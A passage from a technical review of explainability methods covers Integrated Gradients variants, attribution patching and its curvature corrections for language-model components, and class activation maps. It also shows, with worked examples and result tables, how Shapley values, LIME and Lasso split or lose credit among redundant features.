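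| Method | Walker and colleagues: insertion / deletion | Zhuo and Ge: insertion / deletion | Myana and colleagues: insertion / deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.498 / 0.181 | 0.476 / 0.205 | 0.395 / 0.388 |
| Split IG | 0.535 / 0.148 | – | – |
| Guided IG | 0.547 / 0.155 | 0.545 / 0.212 | 0.381 / 0.577 |
| Integrated Decision Gradients | 0.592 / 0.108 | – | – |
| Averaged baselines (Expected IG) | – | 0.557 / 0.116 | – |
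| IG² | – | 0.656 / 0.115 | – |
| SmoothGrad | – | – | 0.183 / 0.514 |
| Entropy-regularized IG | – | – | 0.489 / 0.327 |

The first and third columns are for ResNet-101, one of several networks in those studies. Guided IG has the least consistent results. It does better than Integrated Gradients on both tests in the first column and worse on both in the third. Its deletion results were also worse on all five of Myana and colleagues' other networks.

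Integrated Decision Gradients has the best score in its column, partly because Walker and colleagues place more samples along the path where the output changes quickly. In a separate comparison, the new weighting with evenly spaced samples raised the insertion score from 0.513 to 0.546, and concentrating the samples then raised it to 0.586.

Averaging baselines accounts for nearly all of IG²'s improvement in deletion on ImageNet, though IG² does better on insertion. On photographs of faces, averaging did not improve insertion (0.737, against 0.740 for Integrated Gradients), while IG² reached 0.815. Like other tests that focus on the top-ranked features, these provide little information about weak ones.

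### Components that attribution patching misses

The same problem affects research on how language models work internally. The features in this research are often components such as attention heads (which carry information from one token to another) or neurons. Activation patching measures a component's effect by running the model on two related prompts, such as one that asks which country Barcelona is in and one that asks the same about Beijing. The researcher then runs the first prompt again, replacing the component's activation with the one from the second prompt, and records how much the output changes.

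Each component needs its own run, which is expensive. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, calculate that a prompt of 1,024 tokens gives the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla 2.7 billion neuron activations to test. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from a gradient:

$$\hat{\Delta} = (a' - a)\cdot \nabla_a f,$$

where $a$ is the component's activation in the first run and $a'$ its activation in the second. This assumes that the gradient stays the same all the way from $a$ to $a'$. In the exponential example, it would predict that moving $x$ from 1 back to 0 lowers the output by 0.034, when the real drop is 0.993.

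Attention is particularly prone to this error. An attention head scores a query from one token against keys from others, and a softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. Suppose there are only two tokens to attend to, and one scores 6 points higher than the other. Its weight is 0.998, and the slope is about 0.0025 per point. If replacing its key with another put it 2 points behind, its weight would fall by 0.88, but the gradient estimate of the fall would be only 0.02.

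Kramár and colleagues found a second cause. A component can influence the output both directly and through later layers, and these two effects can nearly cancel. If the direct effect is +1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, the true total is 0.10. Overestimating the size of the indirect effect by 11% makes the estimated total 0.001, a hundred times too small.

These omissions are harder to correct than false alarms. Researchers usually run activation patching only on the components with the highest estimates, which reveals any that scored too high. They don't test components with estimates near zero, so they miss any that scored too low.

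Kramár and colleagues' correction, AtP\*, treats the two causes separately. For queries and keys, it recalculates the attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the rest of the network. For cancelling effects, it repeats the gradient calculation with one layer's contribution blocked at a time and averages the absolute estimates, so a cancellation that depends on a single layer no longer hides the component. In a test on the model Pythia-12B with the city prompts, recalculating attention recovered most of the missed attention components. Blocking layers helped with the worst-missed neurons, but it helped less when the researchers averaged over many prompts, because cancellation often depends on the prompt.

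They also proposed a way to calculate an upper bound on the largest effect still missing. They set aside the top-ranked components, patched random groups of the others, and calculated the bound from the results. The method assumes that effects roughly add up, but this can fail when components are redundant.

### Correcting the estimate with curvature

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, proposed a more general correction. They add the next term of the Taylor expansion, which accounts for how the gradient itself changes:

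$$\hat{\Delta}_{2} = \delta\cdot\nabla_a f + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta, \qquad \delta = a' - a.$$

Here $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the output with respect to the activation. The whole matrix would take a lot of computation, but the product $H\delta$ takes only one more backward pass through the network. The derivatives cover everything between the component and the output, which matters because Zhang and Wang found almost no correlation between this overall curvature and the curvature at the component itself.

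A single correction can still fail deep in a plateau, where the curvature is also close to zero. In the exponential example, it raises the predicted drop from 0.034 to only 0.118, while the actual drop is 0.993. Dividing the move into five steps and correcting each one gives 0.867. On the flat part of the ReLU example, both derivatives are zero, so a single correction adds nothing.

Zhang and Wang tested both versions on three tasks: working out which of two people receives something in a sentence ("names"), completing facts, and choosing a number greater than an earlier one. The table gives the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. Each cell lists the error for attribution patching, then for one correction, then for five.

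| Model | Names | Facts | Greater number |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 18.1 / 12.0 / 3.0 | – | 44.1 / 33.8 / 23.3 |
| Pythia-410M | 22.3 / 47.5 / 18.0 | 68.7 / 65.6 / 64.4 | 35.7 / 25.6 / 21.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 14.8 / 5.7 / 2.9 | 41.6 / 35.8 / 32.1 | – |
| Gemma-2-2B | 16.5 / 9.1 / 6.6 | 51.7 / 43.2 / 40.7 | 7.4 / 0.6 / – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.8 / 8.4 / 3.5 | 53.2 / 50.5 / 48.7 | 19.5 / 7.8 / 6.5 |
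| Gemma-2-9B | – | 60.8 / 57.0 / 56.9 | – |

The correction works well on names in most models, but errors on facts remain large in all of them. For Pythia-410M on names, a single correction step more than doubles the error, because the activations differ too much between the two prompts for one step to follow the curve. Using five steps brings the error below its original level. Integrated Gradients is about as accurate on the smaller models, but Zhang and Wang estimate that it would take about 25 GPU-days per task on models with 8 billion parameters or more.

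An attention head in GPT-2 that detects repeated words has the seventh-largest true effect on the names task, but attribution patching underestimates its effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranks it 27th. A researcher who kept only the top 20 heads would therefore omit it. The correction moves it up to 12th.

Zhang and Wang also use the size of the second term relative to the first as a warning sign. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, though only 36% of the flagged estimates were that wrong. Researchers can then limit the extra computation to the components with flagged estimates.

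A few exact measurements can also improve the estimates. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, noticed that the errors on one prompt often have the same sign. They measured 256 neurons per layer exactly and shifted all the unmeasured estimates by the median error of a small sample. On Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time to check the largest estimates. But since every unmeasured neuron gets the same shift, the correction cannot identify a neuron whose effect the gradient underestimated more than most.

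Their other version learns a separate correction for each component from earlier prompts. On two models, it reduced the error in average effects by 75% to 79% on factual completion, but on one of them it raised the error by 52% on the names task. It uses the size of the gradient estimate to choose which components to measure, and on the factual task it measured only 13% to 18% of the attention heads. A head whose estimate is close to zero on every prompt may therefore never get a correction.

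Even exact activation patching can make an active component look inactive. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove in *Whose Effect Is It?* that the effects of separate parts of an internal state approximately add up to the effect of the whole. So if one part raises the output by 2 and the rest lowers it by 1.9, patching the whole state changes the output by only about 0.1.

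## Class activation maps and the less distinctive parts of an object

Opposing effects can also cancel in a class activation map. The value at each point is the sum of the evidence for and against the class, so a sheep's legs can score near zero even when the network has clearly detected them. Other steps in the calculation also favour the most distinctive part of an object.

### From feature maps to a heatmap

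The coarse grids in a network's last convolutional layer are its feature maps. The networks in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* had 1,024 of them, with 13 × 13 or 14 × 14 cells each. The network averages every feature map over its cells, multiplies each average by a weight for the class, and adds up the results to get the class score. With $f_k(x,y)$ as the value of feature map $k$ in one cell, $w_k^c$ as its weight for class $c$, and $N$ as the number of cells, the score is

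$$S_c = \sum_k w_k^c\, \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x,y} f_k(x,y) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x,y} M_c(x,y), \qquad M_c(x,y) = \sum_k w_k^c f_k(x,y).$$

$M_c$ is the class activation map (CAM). Its average equals the class score, apart from any constant term, so the raw map divides the score exactly among the cells.

The division among pixels is less exact because each cell in the last layer draws on a wide area of the photograph. Evidence from a sheep's neck may therefore appear on the map at its head. *Beyond Discriminative Regions* (Maruf, Daw and colleagues, 2023) compared CAMs with maps of the gradient at each pixel. In small networks whose filters covered a single pixel, the two performed about equally. As the filters grew, the gradient maps recovered more of the areas that the CAMs left out.

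They also tested the methods on PASCAL VOC 2012, a standard collection of photographs with outlined objects from 20 classes. They took the parts of each object that scored below 25% of the CAM's maximum and measured how much of this area each method recovered at its best cut-off. CAMs recovered 43.7% and gradient maps 55.6%. But only 45.9% of the area that the gradient maps highlighted belonged to the right object, compared with 56.1% for CAMs.

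### Small parts, shared parts and the maximum

When feature maps are averaged over the whole grid, patterns that cover a large area get higher averages, and training can compensate by giving small patterns larger weights. Bae, Noh and Kim (2020), in *Rethinking Class Activation Mapping for Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, illustrate this with two feature maps, one for a bird's head and one for its body. Both peak at about 60, but the body covers more cells, so its average is 9.9 and the head's is 2.5. With weights of 0.01 for the body and 0.04 for the head, their contributions to the class score are almost equal (0.099 and 0.100). On the CAM, however, the head peaks at about 60 × 0.04 = 2.4 and the body at about 60 × 0.01 = 0.6, so the body looks only a quarter as bright as the head.

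Bae and colleagues propose averaging only the cells above a set fraction of each feature map's peak, so that the size of the activated area affects the average less. Using only the single highest cell makes localization worse, because detecting a second part of the object then doesn't raise the score. In *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, a network with this maximum pooling failed to locate 45.3% of objects, compared with 43.0% for average pooling.

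Negative weights especially affect features shared between classes. Suppose the front of a vehicle activates a feature map at 10, with a weight of +0.3 for "train" and −0.2 for "bus", and the other feature maps add 1.5 to the "bus" score in that cell. The cell's "bus" total is 1.5 − 2 = −0.5. Most implementations set negative values to zero, so the front of the bus looks the same on the map as empty sky. This may be why the front and upper part were missing from the "bus" map in Chen and Sun's photograph. One could test this by covering the front of the bus and measuring the change in the scores for "bus", "car" and "train".

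Bae and colleagues found that negative weights often fall on the object itself. They made separate maps from the feature maps with positive and negative weights, and compared both with boxes drawn around the objects. On ImageNet and on CUB, a collection of bird photographs, the two kinds of map overlapped the boxes almost equally. They therefore set negative weights to zero before summing the feature maps. *Beyond Softmax* (2025) also found that this generally improves localization. But setting negative weights to zero would give the front of the bus a score of 1.5 by discarding real evidence against "bus", and the map would no longer add up to the class score.

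Chen and Sun's bird had raw scores of 130 for the head and 35 for the tail. Dividing the map by its maximum turned these into 1.00 and 0.27. This leaves their ratio unchanged, but when a researcher applies the same cut-off to every photograph, whether the tail is kept depends on the head's score as well as its own. A cut-off of 0.20, as in the original CAM work, keeps the tail. If the head had scored 200, the tail's normalized score would have been 0.175 and the cut-off would have removed it, even though its raw score was still 35.

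Bae and colleagues therefore set the cut-off relative to the map's 90th percentile instead of its maximum. In their example of two photographs, the usual rule kept 23% of the map with a sharp peak and 40% of the map without one. The percentile rule kept about 35% of both.

Another common normalization subtracts the minimum before dividing, which can make the background too bright. Suppose the bird's head scores 130, its tail 35 and the sky 0, but one corner of the picture scores −200. Subtracting the minimum and dividing by the new maximum gives 1.00 for the head, 0.71 for the tail and 0.61 for the sky. In *Normalization Matters in Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, Kim, Choe and colleagues (2021) found such extreme low values in many images and proposed subtracting a low percentile instead, so that a few cells can't brighten the whole map. In their tests, the percentile rule from Bae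 and colleagues made ordinary CAMs more accurate on ImageNet but less accurate on two other datasets.

Normalization can't separate a faint part of an object from background with the same raw score. *CREAM* (2022) gives this as the reason CAMs locate objects incompletely.

### Grad-CAM's averaged gradients

Grad-CAM's weight for each feature map is the average gradient of the class score over all the map's cells:

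$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x,y} \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial f_k(x,y)}, \qquad M_c(x,y) = \max\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c f_k(x,y),\ 0\Big).$$

If the network ends in average pooling and a single layer of weights, the gradient is $w_k^c/N$ in every cell. Averaging the gradients then loses no information, and the result is the ordinary CAM on a different scale, so it has all the faults described above.

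In other networks, the gradient can vary from cell to cell, and averaging it can cancel real evidence. Suppose a feature map has four cells. In the cell at the sheep's legs, the value is 10 and the gradient is 0.8. The gradient in each of the other three cells is −0.3. The average gradient is −0.025, so the legs get a score of −0.25 and vanish from the map. Multiplying the value at the legs by the gradient there would have given 8.

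LayerCAM avoids the averaging by weighting each cell by its own gradient if that gradient is positive, and it combines maps from several layers. Grad-CAM++ keeps one weight per feature map but calculates it from a weighted average of the positive gradients. Either method would show the legs in this example, but both ignore negative gradients and so leave out some of the evidence against the class.

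### Parts with a faint score

Sun, Zhang and Barnes (2021) found in *Inferring the Class Conditional Response Map for Weakly Supervised Semantic Segmentation* that the areas with positive CAM scores together covered 84% of the area of the labelled objects in the PASCAL VOC 2012 training photographs. Much of what seems to be missing from the maps therefore has a positive score that is too low to see. Lowering the cut-off to zero would not outline the objects, because the positive areas also include background.

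Sun and colleagues suspect that a strong response to the head suppresses responses to other parts inside the network, through negative weights and normalization in earlier layers. They consider the exact path too hard to trace in a deep network, so they remove the head from view instead. Their method has two parts, neither of which retrains the classifier:

- **Splitting.** They compute a CAM, find its centre of mass, and cut the photograph into four pieces at that point. The classifier processes each piece separately, and they join the four resulting maps. In the piece without the sheep's head, other parts of the animal become brighter.
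- **Hiding.** They cover the areas above a threshold of 0.7 with the photograph's average colour, run the classifier again, and repeat until the newly highlighted area is less than 1% of the picture. They then add up the maps from all the rounds.

They scored the maps by overlap, which is the area shared by the map and the labelled object divided by the total area the two cover, averaged over the classes. Splitting alone raised the overlap from 48.0% to 49.9%, hiding alone raised it to 50.2%, and both together raised it to 52.2%. Processing 1,464 photographs took 40 minutes instead of 13, while retraining a classifier on the full training set took six hours.

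If the legs light up only after the head is hidden, the classifier can use them when the head is unavailable, but they may not have affected the score of the original photograph. The map can also mislead when the class is absent. A piece containing only grass still has a highest-scoring cell for "sheep", and dividing by the maximum would make that cell as bright as a head. The class score for each altered photograph is therefore worth recording along with the map.

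### Erasing parts during training

Most erasing methods change the classifier itself. Hide-and-Seek covers random patches of the training images so the network has to learn other parts of the object. ACoL trains two branches and erases the areas that each branch highlights from the other branch's input. ADL randomly drops the most active areas of the feature maps.

Kim and colleagues compared these methods with plain CAMs under different normalizations. The table shows the average score over three networks, first with the minimum subtracted and then with the low percentile they use subtracted. For ImageNet and CUB, the score is the percentage of images in which a box around the highlighted area matched the object's true box, averaged over three levels of strictness for what counts as a match. For OpenImages, it is a pixel-by-pixel precision score.

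| Method | ImageNet | CUB | OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | 62.4 / 64.2 | 61.1 / 64.3 | 60.0 / 60.6 |
| Hide-and-Seek | 62.6 / 64.1 | 60.6 / 67.9 | 57.4 / 58.6 |
| ACoL | 61.1 / 61.6 | 60.0 / 61.8 | 56.3 / 57.0 |
| ADL | 61.7 / 64.3 | 61.1 / 63.9 | 56.9 / 57.1 |

Only Hide-and-Seek clearly improves on a plain CAM, and only on bird images with the new normalization. On OpenImages, all three erasing methods do worse than the plain CAM.

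The results also depend on the network. Wang, Oramas and Tuytelaars (2021), in *MinMaxCAM*, list ACoL as 6.3 points worse than CAM on birds with VGG16 but 3.5 points better with ResNet-50, while ADL is 2.6 points better with VGG16 and 4.6 points worse with ResNet-50. They also point out that some networks have the opposite fault and produce CAMs that spread over the background or even the whole picture. Their method adjusts the final weights with two penalties, one that enlarges the highlighted area and one that shrinks it. With VGG16 and ResNet-50 respectively, it improved on CAM by 2.2 and 2.0 points on ImageNet and by 6.5 and 4.3 points on birds.

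Earlier papers reported larger gains for erasing. In *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* (2020), Choe, Oh and colleagues found that researchers had chosen their settings using labelled object locations, which the task is supposed to do without. According to Kim and colleagues, almost none of the methods improved on the original CAM once Choe and colleagues tuned them all in the same way.

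### Prototypes of an object's parts

Chen and Sun leave the classifier as it is and replace the class weights. They collect the cells that ordinary CAMs highlight in a class's training photographs, including those highlighted only faintly, and group them into 12 clusters for PASCAL VOC. They keep a cluster's centre as a prototype if the classifier assigns it to the class with high confidence. For sheep, the prototypes might represent the head, the legs and the body. They build prototypes for background such as grass from the remaining cells.

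For a new photograph, they measure how closely each cell resembles each prototype using cosine similarity, which compares the pattern of a cell's values and ignores their overall size. Each cell's value in the map is its average similarity to the object prototypes minus its average similarity to the background prototypes.

In the bird example, the head matches the "head" prototype with a similarity of 1.0, and the tail matches the "tail" prototype with 0.9. After averaging, subtracting the background and dividing by the maximum, the head gets 1.00 and the tail 0.83, compared with 1.00 and 0.27 on the ordinary CAM. Both methods divide by the maximum, so the improvement comes from the scores before division. The bird classifier's weights explain the gap on the ordinary CAM. Eight of the ten largest weights belong to feature maps that are among the ten most active at the head, but only two belong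 to feature maps that are among the ten most active at the tail.

On PASCAL VOC, the method increased the share of the object that the map recovered, from 65.2% to 77.2%, with almost no loss of precision. The overlap rose from 48.8% to 54.9%. On MS COCO, a larger dataset with 80 classes, the share recovered barely changed (64.6% to 64.7%), but the overlap rose from 33.1% to 35.4% because subtracting the background prototypes removed false highlights.

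The prototypes can still miss parts of an object. A part that ordinary CAMs leave out in every training photograph can't form a cluster, and the confidence filter can reject parts that fit several classes. Things that usually appear together are also hard to separate. Chen and Sun show a map for "train" that spreads onto the railway track and one for "TV monitor" that spreads onto the keyboard.

### Region-CAM and its competitors

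*Region-CAM* (Cai and Abhayaratne, 2025) fills in more of the object. It scores each cell by adding up its positive gradients over several layers, and sorts the cells of each layer into ten groups with similar features. It then replaces each cell's score with the average for its group, using groups from a deep layer first and then groups from shallower layers, whose edges follow the object more closely. The gradients alone reach 54.1% overlap on PASCAL VOC, and averaging over groups raises this to 60.1%.

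The table compares several methods from their tests. The first column gives the overlap at each method's best cut-off, and the second gives the average over all cut-offs from 0 to 1. The third shows how often the classifier's first answer was still right after they covered the areas of ImageNet photographs above 85% of each map's maximum. With nothing covered, it was right 70.0% of the time.

| Method | Best overlap (%) | Average overlap (%) | Accuracy after covering (%) |
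|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | 46.5 | 26.8 | – |
| Grad-CAM | 44.8 | 25.6 | 62.5 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 43.6 | 26.8 | 65.3 |
| LayerCAM | 54.0 | 26.6 | 68.5 |
| Region-CAM | 60.1 | 38.4 | 57.2 |

LayerCAM outperforms CAM only with a well-chosen cut-off. Cai and Abhayaratne explain that only a few points on its maps keep high values, while most of the object stays faint. Region-CAM does much better on both measures of overlap. It gains 13.6 points over CAM at the best cut-off, compared with 6.1 for Chen and Sun's prototypes and 4.2 for splitting and hiding. The three studies used different set-ups, but their CAM baselines were similar, between 46.5% and 48.8%.

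Cai and Abhayaratne take the last column as evidence that Region-CAM best identifies the areas the classifier needs, but the test doesn't hold the covered area constant. Region-CAM gives whole groups of cells the same score, so a cut-off at 85% of the maximum probably covers much more of the picture than with LayerCAM's scattered points. Covering more of a picture lowers accuracy even when the area is poorly chosen. A fairer comparison would cover the same number of pixels for every method.

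### Whether a map should fill the object

Most of these methods are for weakly supervised segmentation, in which researchers train a program to outline objects without giving it example outlines. They use the CAM as a first draft of the outline, so a CAM that omits the legs is a bad draft whether or not the classifier used the legs.

Unlike a segmentation map, an explanation should show what the classifier relies on. Training can easily produce a classifier that depends only on the sheep's head. A map that fills the whole sheep would then get a perfect overlap score but misdescribe the classifier. Conversely, if a classifier recognizes trains partly by the railway track, a faithful map should highlight the track, but this counts as an error when the map is scored by its overlap with the outlined train. Chen and Sun's background prototypes would tend to remove this evidence, even though a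 user checking the classifier for shortcuts would most want to see it. Cai and Abhayaratne note that methods designed for explanation may highlight background or other objects, which makes them less suitable for segmentation.

The fuller maps also lose the exact link to the class score. The values in an ordinary CAM, before any are removed or rescaled, add up to that score. A high value on a prototype map means that a cell resembles something often found in pictures of the class, but the cell may not have raised the score. With Region-CAM, a cell whose own gradient is zero can get a high value from similar cells in its group. These methods can suggest which parts to test, but they can't show that the classifier uses those parts.

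A map's coverage is the share it shows of the features the classifier uses. So the share of the object that the map fills is a poor substitute for coverage. The two are equal only if the classifier uses the whole object and nothing else.

### Why this class and not that one

Some researchers criticize CAMs for showing too many shared features. *Finer-CAM* (2025) argues that the features which raise the score for one species of bird often raise the scores of similar species too, so an ordinary CAM fails to show what tells them apart. Its remedy is to explain the difference between two class scores. With a setting $\gamma$ for the strength of the comparison, the map for class $c$ against a reference class $r$ becomes

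$$M_{c,r}(x,y) = M_c(x,y) - \gamma M_r(x,y).$$

Suppose the head scores 6 for "sheep" and 1 for "goat", and the legs score 4 for both. At $\gamma = 0$, the map is the ordinary CAM, with 6 for the head and 4 for the legs. At $\gamma = 0.5$, the head scores 5.5 and the legs score 2. At $\gamma = 1$, the head scores 5 and the legs score 0. The legs are rightly absent from the last map, because they don't help the classifier distinguish a sheep from a goat.

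Chen and Sun's complaint that CAMs omit shared parts and this one can both be right, even though they seem to contradict each other. Many classifiers use a softmax to turn class scores into probabilities, which depend only on the differences between the scores. Adding the same amount to every class's weight for a feature map therefore leaves the probabilities unchanged but adds the same pattern to every class's CAM. Two classifiers could give identical probabilities for every photograph even if the legs are bright in one classifier's "sheep" map and not in the other's. Subtracting the full "goat" map from the "sheep" map removes this ambiguity. The ambiguity does not arise in the same way for classifiers that judge each class separately.

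A map can also reflect a comparison between classes that no one intended. If there are only two classes and Grad-CAM explains the probability of "sheep" instead of its raw score, the gradient depends on the difference between the weights for "sheep" and "goat". In a network with average pooling and one layer of weights, legs that count equally for both classes then score zero, as they do in Finer-CAM at $\gamma = 1$. Comparing two Grad-CAM maps therefore requires knowing whether each explains the probability or the raw score.

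Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *DiffCAM*, compare a photograph with a group of real examples instead of with another class score. They average the photograph's feature maps to get a vector $z$, calculate the mean $\mu$ of the same vectors for the reference group, and weight the feature maps by

$$w = S^{-1}(z - \mu),$$

where the matrix $S$ describes how much the reference examples vary among themselves. A feature map gets a large weight if the photograph differs from the group in a way that the group's members rarely differ from each other.

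Li and colleagues' motivating example is a model that predicts whether students will pass a language test, mainly from their writing. One student fails despite writing as well as the average student who passes. Li and colleagues argue that the student's weak reading explains the failure better, despite its lower weight in the model. The argument is sound, but an attribution can give the same answer and still use the model's weights if its baseline is the average student who passes. Suppose the model adds twice the writing mark to the reading mark. The student has 70 for writing and 40 for reading, and the students who pass average 70 for both. Writing then contributes 2 × (70 − 70) = 0, and reading contributes 40 − 70 = −30.

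DiffCAM's formula contains no class weights. This lets it work on networks that have no classes, but a feature that the final layer ignores can also appear on the map. In a removal test on ImageNet, DiffCAM did about as well as established methods, so the areas it highlights usually seem to matter to the classifier.

Looking for differences doesn't always produce a smaller map. On handwritten digits, with all the other digits as the reference group, DiffCAM highlighted more of each digit than the methods it was compared with. With only zeros as the reference, it highlighted the bottom of a 9, the part that distinguishes it from a 0. On chest X-rays, DiffCAM located pneumonia somewhat better than Grad-CAM did (0.492 against 0.467 on a score combining precision and recall). Both methods located collapsed lungs poorly (0.093 for DiffCAM and 0.076 for Grad-CAM).

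Eckstein and colleagues compare each image with an artificial counterpart. They train a generator to turn images of one class into images of another while changing as little as possible, and keep the result only if the classifier gives the new class a probability of at least 0.8. They then use this counterpart as the baseline for Integrated Gradients and similar methods, most of which give a score of zero to anything the generator left unchanged.

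They test each map by copying the highlighted pixels from the original into the counterpart and measuring how far the classifier's output moves back towards the original class. The best maps produce a large change with a small highlighted area. This test suits the question of why the classifier chose "sheep" over "goat", but it favours maps that leave out anything the two animals share.

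## How redundant features lose or share their scores

Redundant features such as the head and the wool can each score low, even if either one alone identifies the animal perfectly, because they share a single contribution.

### One contribution, several features

Let $x_1$ stand for the sheep's head, $x_2$ for its wool and $x_3$ for the grass, each 1 if visible and 0 if covered. Either the head or the wool is enough for the model, and the grass adds a little:

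$$f = \min(1,\ x_1 + x_2) + 0.2\,x_3.$$

The output is 1.2 with everything visible and 0 with everything covered. Covering only the head leaves it at 1.2, because the wool alone keeps the first term at 1. The head therefore scores 0, and the wool scores 0 for the same reason. Covering only the grass lowers the output to 1.0, so the grass scores 0.2 and ranks above the head and wool, which are both much stronger features. The scores add up to 0.2, although the output to be explained is 1.2.

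Starting from the covered image and uncovering each feature alone gives the opposite error. The head scores 1, the wool 1 and the grass 0.2. The total of 2.2 counts the same evidence twice.

Shapley values average a feature's contribution over every order of adding the features. The head comes before the wool in half of the orders and raises the output by 1. It adds nothing in the other half, so its value is 0.5. The wool also gets 0.5. The grass adds 0.2 in every order, so it gets 0.2. These scores sum to 1.2, as the completeness axiom requires. Integrated Gradients gives the same scores from an all-zero baseline, because the first term rises for only half of the path.

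Now suppose ten features carry the strong signal instead of two:

$$f = \min(1,\ x_1 + \dots + x_{10}) + 0.2\,x_{11}.$$

In any ordering of the features, only the first copy adds anything, and each copy comes first in a tenth of the orderings. Each copy therefore gets a Shapley value of 0.1, and the weak feature leads again, at 0.2. With $k$ copies, each gets $1/k$, so the weak feature leads whenever there are more than five. The copies together still contribute five times as much as the weak feature, but a reader who looks only at the ranking will miss this.

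### Why a sparse surrogate may keep one copy

Suppose LIME covers each feature at random half of the time. A feature's coefficient is then the average output when it is visible minus the average when it is covered. Uncovering the head changes the output only when the wool is covered, which happens half of the time, so the head's coefficient is 0.5. With ten copies, uncovering one changes the output only when the other nine are all covered, which happens once in 512 cases, so each coefficient is about 0.002. LIME usually gives more weight to samples that resemble the original, and these rarely have nine copies covered, so the coefficient shrinks further.

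| Method | Each of two copies | Each of ten copies | Weak feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one feature | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Add one feature to the baseline | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Shapley values | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Linear fit to random masks | 0.5 | 0.002 | 0.2 |

If LIME is limited to one term, the head and the wool are tied, so chance differences between the random samples determine which one it keeps. The explanation omits the other.

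Copies can also drop out because they move together in the data, like height in centimetres and height in inches. Suppose $x_1 = x_2$ in every sample and the output equals $x_1$. Any two weights with $w_1 + w_2 = 1$ fit perfectly. Lasso, a common way to fit sparse linear models, adds a penalty proportional to $|w_1| + |w_2|$, which is the same for every split into non-negative weights, so the split depends on the details of the fitting algorithm. An algorithm that adds one column at a time will include the first, leaving nothing for the second to explain.

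*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) treats it as a general rule that Lasso keeps exactly one feature from any correlated group. The rule doesn't always hold for loosely correlated features, since Lasso can keep several if each adds enough information.

### Marginal and conditional Shapley values

The interventional and observational Shapley values that Chen and colleagues compared also go by the names marginal and conditional. For a set $S$ of known features, they use

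$$v_{\text{marg}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big], \qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big],$$

where $\bar S$ is the set of absent features. Only the conditional version takes the known values into account when it fills in the absent ones. According to Sarpong and Commey, the two agree only when the features are independent.

For example, the model $f = x_1 + 0.2x_3$ uses $x_1$ but ignores $x_2$, which always equals $x_1$ in the data. The weak feature $x_3$ is independent of both, and each feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability. For an input of all ones, the marginal values of $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ are 0.5, 0 and 0.1. The conditional values are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.1, because each copy determines the other. With nine unused copies instead of one, the marginal value of $x_1$ stays at 0.5, but its conditional value falls to 0.05, below the 0.1 of $x_3$.

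Mohseni, Raff and Gaur (2026) prove the general rule in *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?*. If $m$ features each reveal the same signal exactly and the model depends on only one of them, every one gets the conditional value

$$\phi_j = \frac{1}{m}\Big(f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)]\Big).$$

The first feature to become known accounts for the whole change, and each is first in $1/m$ of the orders.

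An imperfect proxy also gets credit, and the sign of that credit can depend on the dataset. If a model reads only feature $B$, a second feature $R$ with value $r$ gets half the difference between the average output when $R = r$ and the overall average. Suppose $R$ is whether a file contains a certain string, which a malware detector never reads, and the detector's output averages 0.5 in each of two collections of files. If files with the string average 0.8 in the first collection and 0.2 in the second, the string scores +0.15 in the first and −0.15 in the second.

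Marginal values avoid crediting unused features, but they require running the model on combinations that may never occur, such as the header of one program with the contents of another. Conditional values depend only on outputs for realistic inputs, so they are the same for $f = x_1$, $f = x_2$ and the average of the two. An auditor who wants to know which column the model uses therefore needs marginal values or direct tests. Marginal values still dilute credit by splitting it among the copies if the model uses all of them, as in the worked example.

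### Duplicate columns in malware detectors

Mohseni, Raff and Gaur also looked for this effect in detectors for EMBER-2018, a public dataset of features extracted from Windows programs. They used LightGBM and XGBoost, two programs that build a model from many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. They added one exact copy of each of 20 features. In LightGBM, the originals' total SHAP score fell 49.5%, from 4.08 to 2.06, and the copies received 2.26. Predictive performance stayed the same.

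In LightGBM, groups of features lost an average of 44.6% of their score, and adding up to 100 copies per group did not increase the loss. Mohseni and colleagues suggest that the trees split on only a few of the extra copies. The results were much less consistent in XGBoost. The average loss was 37.9% and the median 28.9%, but some groups lost more than 80% and others briefly gained.

The paper describes the detectors as held fixed, which is hard to reconcile with this explanation. Trees built before the copies existed could not split on them, so the explanation works only if the detectors were retrained on the enlarged table. If so, they may use the copies, and SHAP may have reported the change correctly. The experiment shows that duplicating columns can halve the scores an analyst sees, but it doesn't isolate the $1/m$ effect, which concerns copies the model doesn't use.

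### Rankings that change when the model is retrained

Retraining a model with a different random seed can also change which of several redundant features ranks highest. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads give the example of a credit model that uses income and the ratio of debt to income, which are strongly correlated. Income may rank first after one training run and the debt ratio after another, so the reason given to a rejected applicant could depend on the seed.

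They prove that no ranking of such features can have all of these properties:

- Faithful: it places feature $j$ above feature $k$ whenever the model's score for $j$ is higher.
- Stable: it is the same for every model that training might produce.
- Complete: it places one feature above the other in every pair, without ties. This has nothing to do with the completeness axiom or with coverage.

The proof needs only two models that score a pair of features, say income and debt ratio, in opposite orders. A complete ranking has to place one of them higher, say income, and a stable ranking does so for both models. The ranking is then unfaithful to the model that scores debt ratio higher. Caraker and colleagues checked the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step.

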